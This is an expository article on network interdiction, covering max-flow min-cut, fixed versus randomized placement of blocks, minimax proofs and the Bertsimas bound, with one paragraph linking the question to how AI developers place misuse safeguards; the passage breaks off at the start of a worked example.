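# Random and fixed placement of a few safeguards across attack routes

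## Blocking links in a network

Network interdiction is the branch of operations research (the mathematical study of how best to use limited resources) that studies how to stop movement through a network. A defender can block a few links, and an attacker tries to move as much as possible from one end of the network to the other. The classic examples are military supplies on a railway and drugs on their way to a border. In most of the literature, the defender picks one fixed set of links, and the models assume that the attacker will find out which. In a smaller part of the literature, the defender picks the set at random, so the attacker knows the probability of each choice but not which one was made.

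### Networks, flows and cuts

A network consists of points and directed links between them. One point is the start and another is the target. Each link has a capacity, the most that can pass along it in a given period. A route is a chain of links from the start to the target. A flow assigns an amount to each link so that no link carries more than its capacity and the amount entering each intermediate point equals the amount leaving it. The value of the flow is the total that reaches the target. A flow can also be described by listing the amount on each route.

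The meaning of capacity depends on the case. In *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems*, a thesis on drug traffic, Cormican (1995) writes that it can be either the largest volume that smugglers can move without attracting police attention or the number of vessels and people they have available for a crossing.

An example network has a start S, a target T and two intermediate points, A and B. Its four links are S→A with capacity 4, A→T with capacity 3, S→B with capacity 2 and B→T with capacity 5. The route through A can carry at most 3, the capacity of A→T, and the route through B can carry at most 2, the capacity of S→B. The largest flow from S to T is therefore 5.

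A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the start from the target. Any division of the points into two groups, with the start in one and the target in the other, gives a cut made up of every link that leads from the start's group to the target's. The example has four such cuts because A and B can each be in either group.

| Points on the start's side | Links in the cut | Capacity of the cut | Capacity left without its largest link |
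|---|---|---|---|
| S | S→A, S→B | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 |
| S, A | A→T, S→B | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 |
| S, B | S→A, B→T | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 |
| S, A, B | A→T, B→T | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 |

Every route must cross from the start's side of a cut to the target's side, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. Under the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in the 1950s, the largest flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Both are 5 in this network.

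### The standard problem

Now give the defender a budget, written Γ (gamma), which is the number of links the defender can block. A blocked link carries nothing. The attacker sees which links have gone and sends the most that still fits through the rest. If R stands for the set of blocked links, the defender's problem is

minimum over all sets R of Γ links [ maximum over all flows x that avoid R ( value of x ) ].

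To evaluate the formula, we compute the attacker's best flow for each possible R, then choose the R for which that flow is smallest. In the example with Γ = 1, blocking either link on the route through A leaves a flow of 2, and blocking either link on the route through B leaves a flow of 3, so the defender should block S→A or A→T. With Γ = 2, the defender can stop all flow by blocking one link on each route.

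Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, describe the same problem in terms of cuts. The answer is the smallest capacity that remains in any cut after its Γ largest links are blocked. The last column of the table lists the remaining capacity of each cut for Γ = 1, and its smallest entry is again 2.

A defender with a small budget achieves most by blocking links where the attacker depends on only a few, even if those links have large capacities. These links need not form the cut with the smallest total capacity. Suppose that all traffic must cross a bridge of capacity 10 and then spread over five lanes of capacity 1 each. The five lanes form the smallest cut, with a total capacity of 5, but blocking one lane still lets 4 units through. Blocking the bridge stops all traffic, although the bridge has the largest capacity of any link in the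 network.

Links may also differ in how much money, or how many aircraft sorties, it takes to block them. The defender can then block any set of links whose total stays within the budget. In Cormican's example, cocaine reaches Miami from Colombia along two routes, one through Nicaragua that can carry 10 kg a month and one through Jamaica and Nassau that can carry 20 kg. A police force that can block one link should choose any leg of the Jamaican route, which leaves 10 kg. But if blocking that route costs $3 million, blocking the Nicaraguan one costs $1 million and the police have $2 million, they can only close the Nicaraguan route, and 20 kg still arrives.

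In all these versions, the defender moves first and the attacker responds with full knowledge. Economists call this a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game. *The All-Pairs Vitality-Maximization (VIMAX) Problem* (2023) cites a broad survey by Smith and Song, who found that under the assumptions common in interdiction research, its problems are a special case of these games. Full knowledge is a natural assumption for a bombed bridge, which anyone can see, but a much stronger one for a customs patrol that can move overnight. The argument for random placement starts from cases like the patrol.

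### Where the problem came from

The study of maximum flows began with a plan to cut railways. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, traces it to a secret report that T. E. Harris and a retired general, F. S. Ross, wrote for the US Air Force in 1955. The Pentagon declassified the report in 1999 at Schrijver's request. Harris and Ross modelled the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as a network of 44 points and 105 connections. They found a flow of 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to its satellite states and a cut of the same capacity, which they marked as "the bottleneck". Ford and Fulkerson, who took the problem from Harris, presented it as a search for the largest flow, but Schrijver concludes that Harris and Ross were looking for the cut.

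Railway specialists of the time tended to treat a network as a set of separate through lines. Harris and Ross objected in their report, with a warning that still applies, that traffic might get through by some other combination of links even if every one of those lines were out of action.

Harris and Ross were looking for a way to cut all the traffic, but a defender who can block only a few links needs to know which ones matter most. Richard Wollmer, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, looked for the best single link to attack in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network* (1963). In *Removing Arcs from a Network* (1964), he extended the search to any number of links, to learn how badly repairs and accidents could disrupt a road system. His method draws a second network over the first, in which every route corresponds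 to a cut of the original and the length of each link equals the capacity of the link it crosses. Blocking Γ links in the first network then amounts to setting Γ lengths to zero in the second, where a shortest route is easy to find. The method works only if the original network can be drawn on paper without links crossing, which rules out many networks.

The Vietnam War prompted further studies of supply lines, but according to Cormican, most of them fitted one application and were hard to adapt to another. A general method came from the campaign against drugs, first in a 1991 thesis by Steinrauf and then in Wood (1993), *Deterministic network interdiction*. Both wrote the problem as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers (here, 1 for a blocked link and 0 for an open one). This method works for a network of any shape and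 handles differing costs, several starts and targets, and partial blocking.

Wood also proved that the problem is NP-complete even when blocking each link uses the same amount of the budget, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large networks. The difficulty comes from the number of possible placements, since there are 161,700 ways to choose three links out of a hundred and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. When Cormican ran one of the better methods of 1995 on a network of 900 points, it took 24 seconds with a budget of three and 39 seconds with a budget of six, but had not finished after six hours with a budget of nine. Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce the computation. *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (2026) includes rules for simplifying a network in advance, such as merging a link that the defender cannot attack with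 one in line with it that the defender can.

The uses have spread well beyond war. Royset and Wood mention drug enforcement and the protection of power grids and other infrastructure against terrorists, and Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, add the control of floods and of hospital infections. The maximum in the formula represents a decision when the opponent is a smuggler who studies the defences and picks the best way round them, but in flood control it represents only the worst case. In their sketch of the history of smuggling research, Hohzaki and Tanaka note that games between a smuggler and the customs service became popular in the 1980s and 1990s because of the drug problem in the United States.

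### Two roads and one guard

A zero-sum game is a contest in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Interdiction is a zero-sum game if the payoff is the amount that gets through, which the attacker wants to maximize and the defender wants to minimize. A pure strategy is one definite choice. For the defender, it is a particular set of Γ links, called a fixed placement. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, which for the defender is a random placement. The attacker may know the distribution but does not see which set of links is drawn. When either side uses a mixed strategy, both sides care about the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

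The smallest interesting case has two equal roads, one guard and one traveller. The guard stops the traveller if they choose the same road, and only then. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood (1995) study a general form of this game, with many routes and imperfect detection, as a simplified model of drug enforcement in Latin America and the Caribbean.

If the guard always stands on the north road and the traveller knows it, the traveller always goes south and is never stopped. If the guard moves permanently to the south road, the traveller goes north instead. But if the guard chooses a road each morning by tossing a fair coin, the traveller meets the guard with probability 1/2 on either road. On average, half of all trips then fail, even if the traveller knows about the coin.

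A biased coin does worse than a fair one. If the guard stands in the north with probability p, a traveller gets through with probability p by going south and 1 − p by going north, and picks the road with the better chance. At p = 0.7, that is the south road, with a 70 per cent chance of success. The traveller's best chance is lowest when the two probabilities are equal, at p = 1/2.

The traveller faces the same problem in reverse. A traveller who announces a road in advance will always meet the guard there, but one who chooses by coin toss gets through half the time, wherever the guard stands. Each side can therefore guarantee a result of 1/2 however the other plays, and neither can force anything better, so 1/2 is the value of the game.

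John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has such a value. This is the minimax theorem, and for a defender and an attacker it takes the form

minimum over the defender's mixed strategies [ maximum over the attacker's mixed strategies ( expected payoff ) ] = maximum over the attacker's mixed strategies [ minimum over the defender's mixed strategies ( expected payoff ) ].

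Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, interprets the two sides of such an equation as what a player can get by moving first and by moving second. In the two-road game with pure strategies, the traveller always gets through if the guard moves first and never does if the traveller moves first. The order doesn't matter with mixed strategies, as long as the second player learns the first player's probabilities but not the result of the random draw. Bertsimas and colleagues extend this to whole flows, where random placement does as well on average as seeing the attacker's flow before choosing what to block.

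Choosing the guard's road by coin toss helps so much here because a single traveller can take only one road. If the attacker instead sends two convoys, one on each road, the guard stops one of them whether his placement is fixed or random. The result of the toss is still secret, but the attacker no longer has to guess, so the toss doesn't help the defender.

A defender with a small budget can choose the blocked links at random or follow a fixed plan. Which works better, and by how much, depends on what the attacker must commit before learning where the blocks are and on how many routes the attacker can use at once. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. They have a limited number of safeguards, measures that block or may detect a step towards misuse, and many misuse pathways to cover, each a series of steps from access to an AI capability to a harmful outcome. Whether they should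 vary or fix the placement of those safeguards depends on how closely the pathways resemble a network, how much a would-be misuser can learn by probing, and whether an average is the right thing to minimise when a single success could be a catastrophe.

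## What it means for the attacker to commit first

Suppose a smuggler's lorries are already on the road when the police set up roadblocks. The smuggler has committed first, but how much this helps the police depends on what each side knows. The police may have seen which roads the lorries took, or they may be guessing. "The attacker commits first" can describe both situations, but the best way to place the roadblocks differs between them.

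The attacker and defender can move in three possible orders. With a *visible placement*, the defender blocks some links, and the attacker sees which ones before choosing a flow. This is the standard problem, in which the attacker commits to nothing in advance. With a *hidden draw*, the defender chooses a probability for each possible set of links. The attacker knows these probabilities but must choose a flow before learning which set the defender drew. With a *visible flow*, the attacker chooses a flow, and the defender sees it before choosing which links to block.

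*Robust and Adaptive Network Flows* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Stiller, 2013) treats the visible flow as a problem in robust optimisation, which means finding plans that hold up in the worst case. The attacker corresponds to a planner who wants goods to arrive, and the defender corresponds to whatever might break the links.

### Ten feeder roads and two bridges

Ten feeder roads, each with capacity 1, lead from the start to a junction. Two bridges of unlimited capacity, one west and one east, lead from the junction to the target. The defender can block one link, so Γ = 1. If the defender blocks nothing, 10 units get through.

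If the attacker can see the placement, blocking a bridge is useless because the attacker sends all 10 units over the other one. The defender should block a feeder road instead, which leaves 9 units.

With a visible flow, the attacker has to divide the 10 units between the bridges in advance. If 7 go west and 3 go east, the defender blocks the west bridge and only 3 arrive. The attacker does best with an even split, which gets 5 through. The defender gains nothing by choosing at random, because the expected result is an average of the results of the fixed placements, which is never lower than the lowest of them. Against the split of 7 and 3, for instance, choosing a bridge with a fair coin lets 5 through on average, while blocking the west bridge lets only 3 through.

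If the draw is hidden, the defender should choose between the bridges with a fair coin. An attacker who sends w units west and 10 − w east then gets w through half the time and 10 − w the other half, which averages 5 for any w. No other distribution is better for the defender, because an attacker who splits the flow evenly loses at most 5 units, whichever link the defender draws.

| Order of moves | Defender's best choice | Attacker's best choice | Surviving flow |
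|---|---|---|---|
| Visible placement | Block any feeder road | Use the other nine | 9 |
| Hidden draw | Toss a fair coin between the bridges | Split the flow evenly | 5 on average |
| Visible flow | Block the busier bridge | Split the flow evenly | 5 |

Tossing a coin to decide which bridge to close helps the defender only if the attacker doesn't see the result before choosing a flow. An attacker who sees it sends all 10 units across the other bridge, and the defender would have done better to block a feeder. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes committing to a probability distribution from picking a fixed choice at random and committing to that. In the second case the opponent sees the result of the draw before acting, so the player might as well make the best fixed choice every time.

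### What survives when the defender blocks several links

With a larger budget, the surviving flow also depends on what the attacker can do after the defender blocks links. In the fixed-route model, everything the attacker sent along a route is lost if any link on it is blocked. In the re-routable model, the attacker may redirect what is left, as long as no link carries more than the amount already committed to it.

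A smaller network has two feeder roads and two bridges, all of capacity 1. The attacker sends one unit along the first feeder and the west bridge and another along the second feeder and the east bridge. The defender blocks the first feeder and the east bridge. Each route has lost a link, so nothing arrives in the fixed-route model. In the re-routable model, the attacker can still get one unit through by sending it along the second feeder and the west bridge.

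When the defender can block only one link, the two models give the same result. Bertsimas and colleagues show in their work on randomization that the loss is then the amount the attacker had put on the blocked link. The result of 5 in the table therefore holds in both models.

### Why a hidden draw does as well as seeing the flow

The hidden draw and the visible flow both leave 5 units in the example, and this is no coincidence. Theorem 1 of Bertsimas and colleagues states that the two values are equal in every network and for every budget:

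minimum over random placements [ maximum over flows ( expected surviving flow ) ] = maximum over flows [ minimum over fixed placements ( surviving flow ) ].

The left side is the hidden draw, and the right side is the visible flow, where the defender can in effect see the attacker's plan. The proof goes from the left side to the right in four steps.

**Step 1. The attacker may randomise too.** On the left side, the attacker picks a single flow. Allowing the attacker to draw a flow at random from several changes nothing, because the attacker can always replace the draw with the average of those flows and get at least as much through. In mathematical terms, the surviving flow is *concave* in the committed flow, meaning that the average of two flows delivers at least the average of what each would deliver alone.

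To see why it is concave, take any placement and two flows. What survives of each flow fits within the amounts that flow committed to the open links. Half of the first surviving flow plus half of the second therefore fits within the average of the two commitments, so committing to the average delivers at least the average of the two surviving amounts, and sometimes more. In the small network above, with the first feeder and the east bridge blocked, an attacker who tosses a coin between the two routes gets nothing through on either. An attacker who commits half a unit to each route can join the open parts of the two routes and deliver half a unit.

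The second step swaps the order of moves. Both sides now randomise, so by the minimax theorem the attacker can choose a distribution first and the defender can reply without changing the value of the game. Bertsimas and colleagues use Abraham Wald's version of the theorem, which requires only one side to have finitely many pure strategies. Von Neumann's earlier version doesn't suffice because the attacker can divide a flow in infinitely many ways and so has infinitely many pure strategies. The defender has finitely many, because a network with finitely many links has finitely many sets of Γ links. In the example there are 12 such sets, one for each link.

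**Step 3. The defender does not need to randomize.** The defender now moves second and knows the probability with which the attacker draws each flow. As with a visible flow, a mixture only averages the results of the placements in it, so the best fixed placement does at least as well as any mixture.

**Step 4: remove the attacker's randomization.** We can again replace the attacker's distribution with its average flow. Against every placement, that flow delivers at least as much as the distribution did on average, so it also delivers at least as much against the worst placement. The attacker now commits to a single flow and the defender responds with the best fixed placement, which is the right side of the equation.

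The equality holds for an attacker who plays well, but against a careless one, spying is more useful than flipping a coin. If the attacker sends all 10 units over the west bridge, a defender who sees this stops all of them, while a defender who flips a coin lets through 5 on average.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove the same result for the fixed-route model, where the surviving flow is the sum of the amounts on the open routes. Matuschke (2025), in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, gives another proof using linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, and here the attacker's and defender's problems are duals of each other.

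The attacker chooses how much to send along each route, and a number λ (lambda), to maximise the total sent minus λ. λ must be at least as large as the loss from any placement. In the example, the attacker sends 10 units, split evenly. No placement destroys more than 5, so λ = 5 and the result is 10 − 5 = 5.

The defender chooses a probability for each placement and a weight for each link, minimising the sum of each link's capacity times its weight. For every route, the probability that a safeguard hits it plus the weights of its links must be at least 1. Choosing between the bridges with a fair coin hits every route with probability 1/2, so a weight of 1/2 on each feeder road and 0 on the bridges is enough. The total is 10 × 1 × 1/2 = 5. Since the attacker can secure 5 and the defender can hold the attacker to 5, neither solution can be improved. The weight of 1/2 on a feeder road is also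 the amount that an eleventh feeder road would add to the surviving flow.

### How the premises can fail

The proof assumes a finite set of placements, a payoff that is concave in the flow, and an attacker who can average flows. Any of these assumptions may be false in a given situation.

If a patrol boat can wait at any point along a coast, the number of possible placements is infinite. Other minimax theorems cover many games with infinitely many choices, but not all. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe described a game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. Even with random choices, the player who wants a high payoff can secure 3/7 by moving second but only 1/3 by moving first. For a patrol, finiteness is usually the least worrying premise, since the defender can divide the coast into a finite number of sections.

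Concavity fails more easily. Suppose the attacker in the example needs at least 6 units at the target and anything less is worthless. If the attacker can see the placement, 9 units arrive and the attack always succeeds. If the defender can see the flow, the defender can cut it to 5 units or less, so the attack always fails. If the placement is random and hidden, the attacker sends everything over one bridge and succeeds half the time. Random placement still helps the defender a great deal, but no longer as much as seeing the flow. The attacker's best plan is now to gamble on one bridge, and replacing that gamble with its average, 5 units on each bridge, would guarantee failure.

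Averaging also fails when the goods come in whole units. Suppose one feeder road is removed, so that the attacker has 9 indivisible crates to send. Against a defender who sees the flow, the best split is 5 and 4, and 4 crates arrive. Against a defender who flips a coin, an average of 4.5 arrive. The difference is small here, but it matters more with fewer units, and most for the lone traveller in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, who cannot be divided. Matuschke treats whole-number flows as a separate problem.

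### Why random placement is never worse on average

A fixed placement is a random placement with probability 1 on a single set of links, so an attacker who knows the distribution also knows the placement. A defender who can choose any distribution can therefore choose any fixed placement, and the best distribution cannot let more through than the best fixed placement. In the example, the defender could still block a feeder with certainty and let 9 through, but another distribution does better. The size of the improvement depends on the network and the budget.

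This holds only for a well-chosen distribution. In the previous section's network, one route can carry 3 units and the other 2, so blocking the larger route leaves 2. Choosing which route to block with a fair coin leaves 2 units half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is worse. As with the two convoys, the attacker uses both routes at once, so the best distribution blocks the larger route every time.

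The argument also doesn't cover a defender who cares about more than the average. Blocking a feeder road never lets through more than 9 units. If the defender tosses a coin between the bridges and the attacker sends everything over one of them, either 0 or 10 units get through. The average of 5 is much lower, but the worst outcome is slightly higher, so a defender who can't let 10 units through should block the feeder.

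*The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (Sadana and Delage, 2020) studies defenders of this kind. Its defender minimises the conditional value at risk, the average over some worst share of outcomes, such as the worst half. By that measure, the coin scores 10 against an attacker who gambles on one bridge, and blocking a feeder scores 9.

Sadana and Delage also warn against a mistake in combining the coin with other risks. In their example, two tunnels and a bridge cross a river, and the defender can close two of the three. Suppose, using numbers chosen here to fit their conditions, that each tunnel carries 10 units and the bridge carries 9. Repairs will take 4 units off one of the tunnels, but nobody knows which, and there is an even chance that snow will take 4 off the bridge. If the defender closes both tunnels, 9 or 5 units cross,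 with equal probability. If the defender closes the bridge and tosses a coin to choose a tunnel, the equally likely results are 10 and 6, so closing both tunnels is better. But a defender who averages over the coin before looking at the bad cases will get 8 for the coin, whichever tunnel is under repair, and a worst case of 9 for closing both tunnels, and so will choose the coin. Sadana and Delage avoid this mistake by treating the result of the toss as another risk, alongside the repairs and the snow.

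The attacker in the model sees where the safeguards have been placed before choosing routes, so randomising cannot help the defender by concealing the placement. It can still help the defender hedge against uncertainty about the capacities. In the experiments, a fixed plan was often the best one. Where a random plan did better, it improved the worst-case risk by 4 per cent on average.

### Randomness and secrecy

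A defender can also leave an attacker uncertain without using a coin, by keeping a fixed placement secret. Suppose the defender always blocks the west bridge and the attacker has no idea which bridge is blocked. The attacker can do no better than split the flow evenly as a precaution, and 5 units arrive, as with the coin.

But the success of the secret placement depends on what the attacker believes. If the west bridge is closer to the police station, the attacker may suspect that the police prefer it, send everything east and get all 10 units through. With a fair coin, the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker suspects, because the same number of units gets through on average however the attacker splits them.

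Whether the hidden placement is fixed or random, an attacker who learns which bridge is closed gets 10 units through, one more than if the defender had openly blocked a feeder. If a leak happens with probability p, the expected flow is 5(1 − p) + 10p, or 5 + 5p. This is below 9 when p is below 0.8, so in this network hiding the placement is worthwhile even if it leaks three times in four. A leak helps the attacker for longer if the placement is fixed, because it stays accurate until the defender decides to change the placement, while a leaked random placement is out of date as soon as the defender redraws.

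As in the two-road game, the defender doesn't need to keep the probabilities secret. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, note that randomised interdiction is equivalent to a game in which both sides move at the same time, so that the attacker doesn't see even the probabilities.

When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, an announcement can even help the player who makes it. Conitzer gives a small game in which the first player gets 1 if both choose at once, 2 by openly committing to a fixed action, and almost 2.5 by openly committing to a nearly even mixture of actions. Each commitment helps by changing the other player's best response.

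This matters in practice because a defender often can't tell how closely an attacker has been watching. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) study games in which guards cover targets and the two sides' interests may differ. They had in mind systems such as the one that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. They prove that if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best distribution to announce is also a best choice against an attacker who hasn't seen it. The result does not hold when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

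An attacker may see some but not all of the random placement, perhaps by driving past one checkpoint on the way. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if a guard is there and −2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. If nothing leaks, the defender should cover targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which gives an expected payoff of 0 whichever target the attacker chooses.

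If the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard, the defender's payoff depends on which targets are guarded together, as well as how often each one is guarded. The defender can produce the probabilities above by guarding targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time and targets 3 and 4 together the rest of the time. Seeing whether target 1 has a guard then reveals the whole placement, and the defender's payoff falls to −4/3. The defender can also produce the same probabilities by choosing randomly among all six pairs of targets. The attacker then learns less from target 1, and the payoff is −8/9.

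The best plan uses different probabilities from the original. The defender always guards target 1 and sends the other guard to target 2 with probability 5/9 and to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The payoff is −1/3. The attacker learns nothing from looking at target 1 because it is always guarded, and the defender randomizes only among the targets that the attacker can't see.

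## How much random placement can gain

In the network with ten feeder roads and two bridges, 9 units survive the best fixed placement and 5 survive the best random one, so random placement nearly halves the surviving flow. Bertsimas and colleagues prove a limit on this gain that holds for every network and every budget:

flow surviving the best fixed placement ≤ (Γ + 1) × flow surviving the best random placement.

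A defender who can block one link can at best halve the surviving flow by randomising, and one who can block two can at best cut it to a third. This assumes, as before, that the attacker sees a fixed placement but knows only the probabilities of a random one.

### Networks that approach the limit

The ratio in the example is 9/5, or 1.8, and adding feeder roads brings it closer to 2. With K feeder roads of capacity 1, a defender with one visible block can do no better than close a feeder road, which leaves K − 1 units. Choosing which bridge to block by coin toss leaves K/2 on average.

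For a larger budget of Γ closures, suppose there are Γ + 1 bridges. If the attacker can see the placement, closing Γ bridges achieves nothing because the remaining one can carry all the flow. The defender closes Γ feeder roads instead, and K − Γ units arrive. If the attacker can't see the placement, the defender picks one bridge to leave open, with equal probabilities, and closes the rest. Each unit has a 1/(Γ + 1) chance of being on the open bridge, so K/(Γ + 1) units arrive on average. The attacker can secure that amount by spreading the flow evenly over the bridges, provided there are at least as many feeder roads as bridges.

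| Feeder roads | Γ = 1, two bridges: fixed / random | Ratio | Γ = 2, three bridges: fixed / random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 / 3 | 1.67 | 4 / 2 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 29 / 15 | 1.93 | 28 / 10 | 2.80 |
| 300 | 299 / 150 | 1.99 | 298 / 100 | 2.98 |

The ratio never reaches Γ + 1, but with enough feeder roads it comes as close as we like, so no smaller limit holds for every network.

The limit applies to the flow that survives, but random placement can increase the amount stopped by a much larger factor. With 300 feeder roads and one block, the best fixed placement stops 1 unit, while placing the block by coin flip stops 150.

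### Why the gain cannot be larger

The proof rests on a cautious plan for the attacker. Suppose the attacker never puts more than some amount θ (theta) on any link. Γ blocked links then carry at most Γθ between them, so whatever the defender does, the attacker gets through at least

(largest flow with at most θ on every link) − Γθ.

The attacker chooses θ to make this guarantee as large as possible. Bertsimas and colleagues take this auxiliary problem from the earlier work *Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*. In the network with ten feeders and two bridges, a cap θ between 1 and 5 allows a flow of 2θ and guarantees θ. Above 5, the flow stays at 10 and the guarantee is 10 − θ. The best cap is therefore 5, which guarantees 5 units.

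Let θ now be the best cap, or the largest one if several are equally good. Let V be the flow it allows, and let G = V − Γθ be the flow it guarantees the attacker. The attacker can secure G against every placement, so no random placement can push the surviving flow below G. To prove the limit, we need to show that some fixed placement leaves a flow of at most (Γ + 1)G.

By the max-flow min-cut theorem, V is the capacity of the smallest cut when every link counts for at most θ. If the attacker raises the cap slightly, the capacity of such a cut grows by the increase times the number of its links wider than θ, while the deduction Γθ grows by the increase times Γ. The guarantee must fall, because θ was the largest of the best caps, so at least one smallest cut has fewer than Γ links wider than θ. The defender can block all of those links, and the rest of that cut can carry at most V, so the best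 fixed placement leaves no more than V.

If G is at least V/(Γ + 1), the proof is finished, because V is then at most (Γ + 1)G.

If G is less than θ, then V is less than (Γ + 1)θ, because G = V − Γθ. Lowering the cap slightly can't raise the guarantee, so at least one smallest cut has Γ or more links of capacity θ or above. Each of these links adds θ to the cut's total of V, which is less than (Γ + 1)θ, so there are exactly Γ of them. A defender who blocks them leaves V − Γθ, which is G, so the best fixed placement does as well as any random one.

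### When the gain is zero

A fixed plan is also enough when some cut has no more than Γ links, because the defender can block the whole cut and nothing gets through, whatever the attacker knows.

Another case is a network of n parallel links from the start to the target, each of capacity 1. The attacker fills all of them, so any Γ blocks stop exactly Γ units, and n − Γ units arrive whether the placement is fixed or random.

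Disser and Matuschke (2017), in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*, prove a result that extends this to every network whose links all have the same capacity. If that capacity is 1 and the smallest cut has n links, the largest flow is n. No link carries more than 1 unit, so Γ blocks destroy at most Γ units, and an attacker who commits to any largest flow keeps at least n − Γ. A defender can hold the attacker to n − Γ with a fixed placement on the smallest cut. Two different capacities are enough to allow the full range of gains, since the networks in the table above have only feeders of capacity 1 and bridges of unlimited capacity.

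The bridges matter because they have spare capacity. If the ten feeders stay the same and each of the two bridges has a capacity c of at least 5, the attacker can still guarantee 5 units by splitting the flow evenly, and the coin flip still limits the attacker to 5. But a defender whose placement is visible can either close a feeder, which leaves 9 units, or close a bridge, which leaves c units (or 10, if c exceeds 10).

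| Capacity of each bridge | Best fixed placement | Best random placement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 9 or more | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |

At a capacity of 5, both bridges are full, so traffic from a closed bridge cannot be rerouted, and even an announced closure stops half the flow. Each unit of spare capacity lets the attacker shift one more unit away from a closure he can see, until the defender does better by closing a feeder. If the defender hides the draw, the attacker cannot make this shift because he does not know which bridge is closed.

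The same reasoning applies to any network in which a single flow fills every link, provided the attacker can re-route. Committing to that flow reserves all the capacity for the attacker. After some links are blocked, he can use the open ones in full, just as he could if he had seen the placement in advance, so the defender gains nothing by hiding it.

Spare capacity is necessary for a gain in such cases, but it isn't sufficient. For example, four feeders and six bridges, all of capacity 1, leave spare capacity on the bridges. A defender with one block can close a feeder, so that 3 units arrive, and no random placement does better. Randomness helps when the attacker would have to put a lot of traffic on a few links but could avoid any of them he knew to be closed.

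### Fixed routes and re-routing

With two or more blocks, the gain also depends on what the attacker can do after the blocks are placed. As before, R is the set of blocked links.

In the fixed-route model, the attacker commits to an amount x(P) on every route P. The amounts on all the routes through a link must add up to no more than its capacity. The surviving flow is

the sum of x(P) over all routes P that contain no link in R.

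In the re-routable model, the attacker commits to an amount x(e) on every link e, and these amounts must form a flow. The surviving flow is

the largest value of any flow y with y(e) ≤ x(e) on every open link and y(e) = 0 on every link in R.

In both models, the best random placement leaves as much as would remain if the attacker committed first and the defender then chose the R that is worst for the attacker. Theorem 1 shows this for the re-routable model, and a companion theorem shows it for fixed routes. This equality makes small examples easier to check by hand.

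An attacker who can re-route never does worse, since he can always leave the surviving traffic where it is. An attacker who sees the placement does at least as well again, because he can plan for the open links alone. The two models don't differ for him, since he never sends anything towards a blocked link. The values therefore always come in the same order:

random placement, fixed routes ≤ random placement, re-routable ≤ fixed placement.

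The fixed-route model roughly fits a smuggler whose drivers leave with sealed orders and no radio. The re-routable model fits better if the smuggler has bribed officials to let a certain number of lorries pass on each road and can redirect the lorries by phone. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (Mies, Peis and Wierz, 2018) mostly uses fixed routes because production and logistics networks usually reserve capacity in advance and take time to change.

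With fixed routes, the amounts on the links don't determine how much survives. Mies and colleagues give a flow that keeps 1 unit in the worst case when the planner divides it into routes one way, and nothing when it is divided another way. The same happens at a junction with three roads in and three roads out, where the roads in each set carry 2, 1 and 1 units and the defender has two blocks. If the planner joins the two busy (2-unit) roads into one route and pairs each quiet road in with a quiet road out, the worst pair of blocks destroys 3 of the 4 units. If the busy road in feeds the two quiet roads out, and the quiet roads in feed the busy road out, blocking the two busy roads destroys everything. An attacker who can re-route keeps at least 1 unit in both cases.

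Other models are stricter or looser than these two, and some have similar names. In the "reroutable flows" of *Rerouting flows when links fail* (Matuschke, McCormick and Oriolo, 2017), only interrupted traffic may change course, starting from where it was stopped, and all of it must still arrive. The re-routable model used here lets the attacker rearrange all the traffic but allows some to be lost. *Robust Static and Dynamic Maximum Flows* (Biefel, Kuchlbauer and colleagues, 2022) describes a much stricter "arc model", in which the planned flow out of each intermediate point can be no more than what would still reach it if the defender blocked any Γ of its incoming links.

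### Why one block makes no difference

With one block, the two models agree because the attacker loses the amount on the blocked link in both. This is obvious when routes are fixed but needs an argument when the attacker can re-route.

We can assume the committed flow has no loops, since loops only waste capacity. The points that traffic can reach after crossing the blocked link, including the target, then form a group that committed traffic can enter but never leave. The links into this group, including the blocked one, therefore form a cut that every unit of flow crosses exactly once, so the amounts committed to them add up to the whole flow. Without the blocked link, the others can carry only the whole flow minus the amount committed to that link, so the attacker can't recover any of that amount by re-routing.

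With two blocks, re-routing can save traffic that fixed routes would lose, as in the small network with two feeders and two bridges in the previous section.

### One network worked in full

In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, all three values differ. Twelve narrow roads of capacity 1 and one wide road of capacity 18 lead from the start to a junction. Three exits of unlimited capacity lead from the junction to the target. The defender can block two links. If the defender blocks none, 30 units get through.

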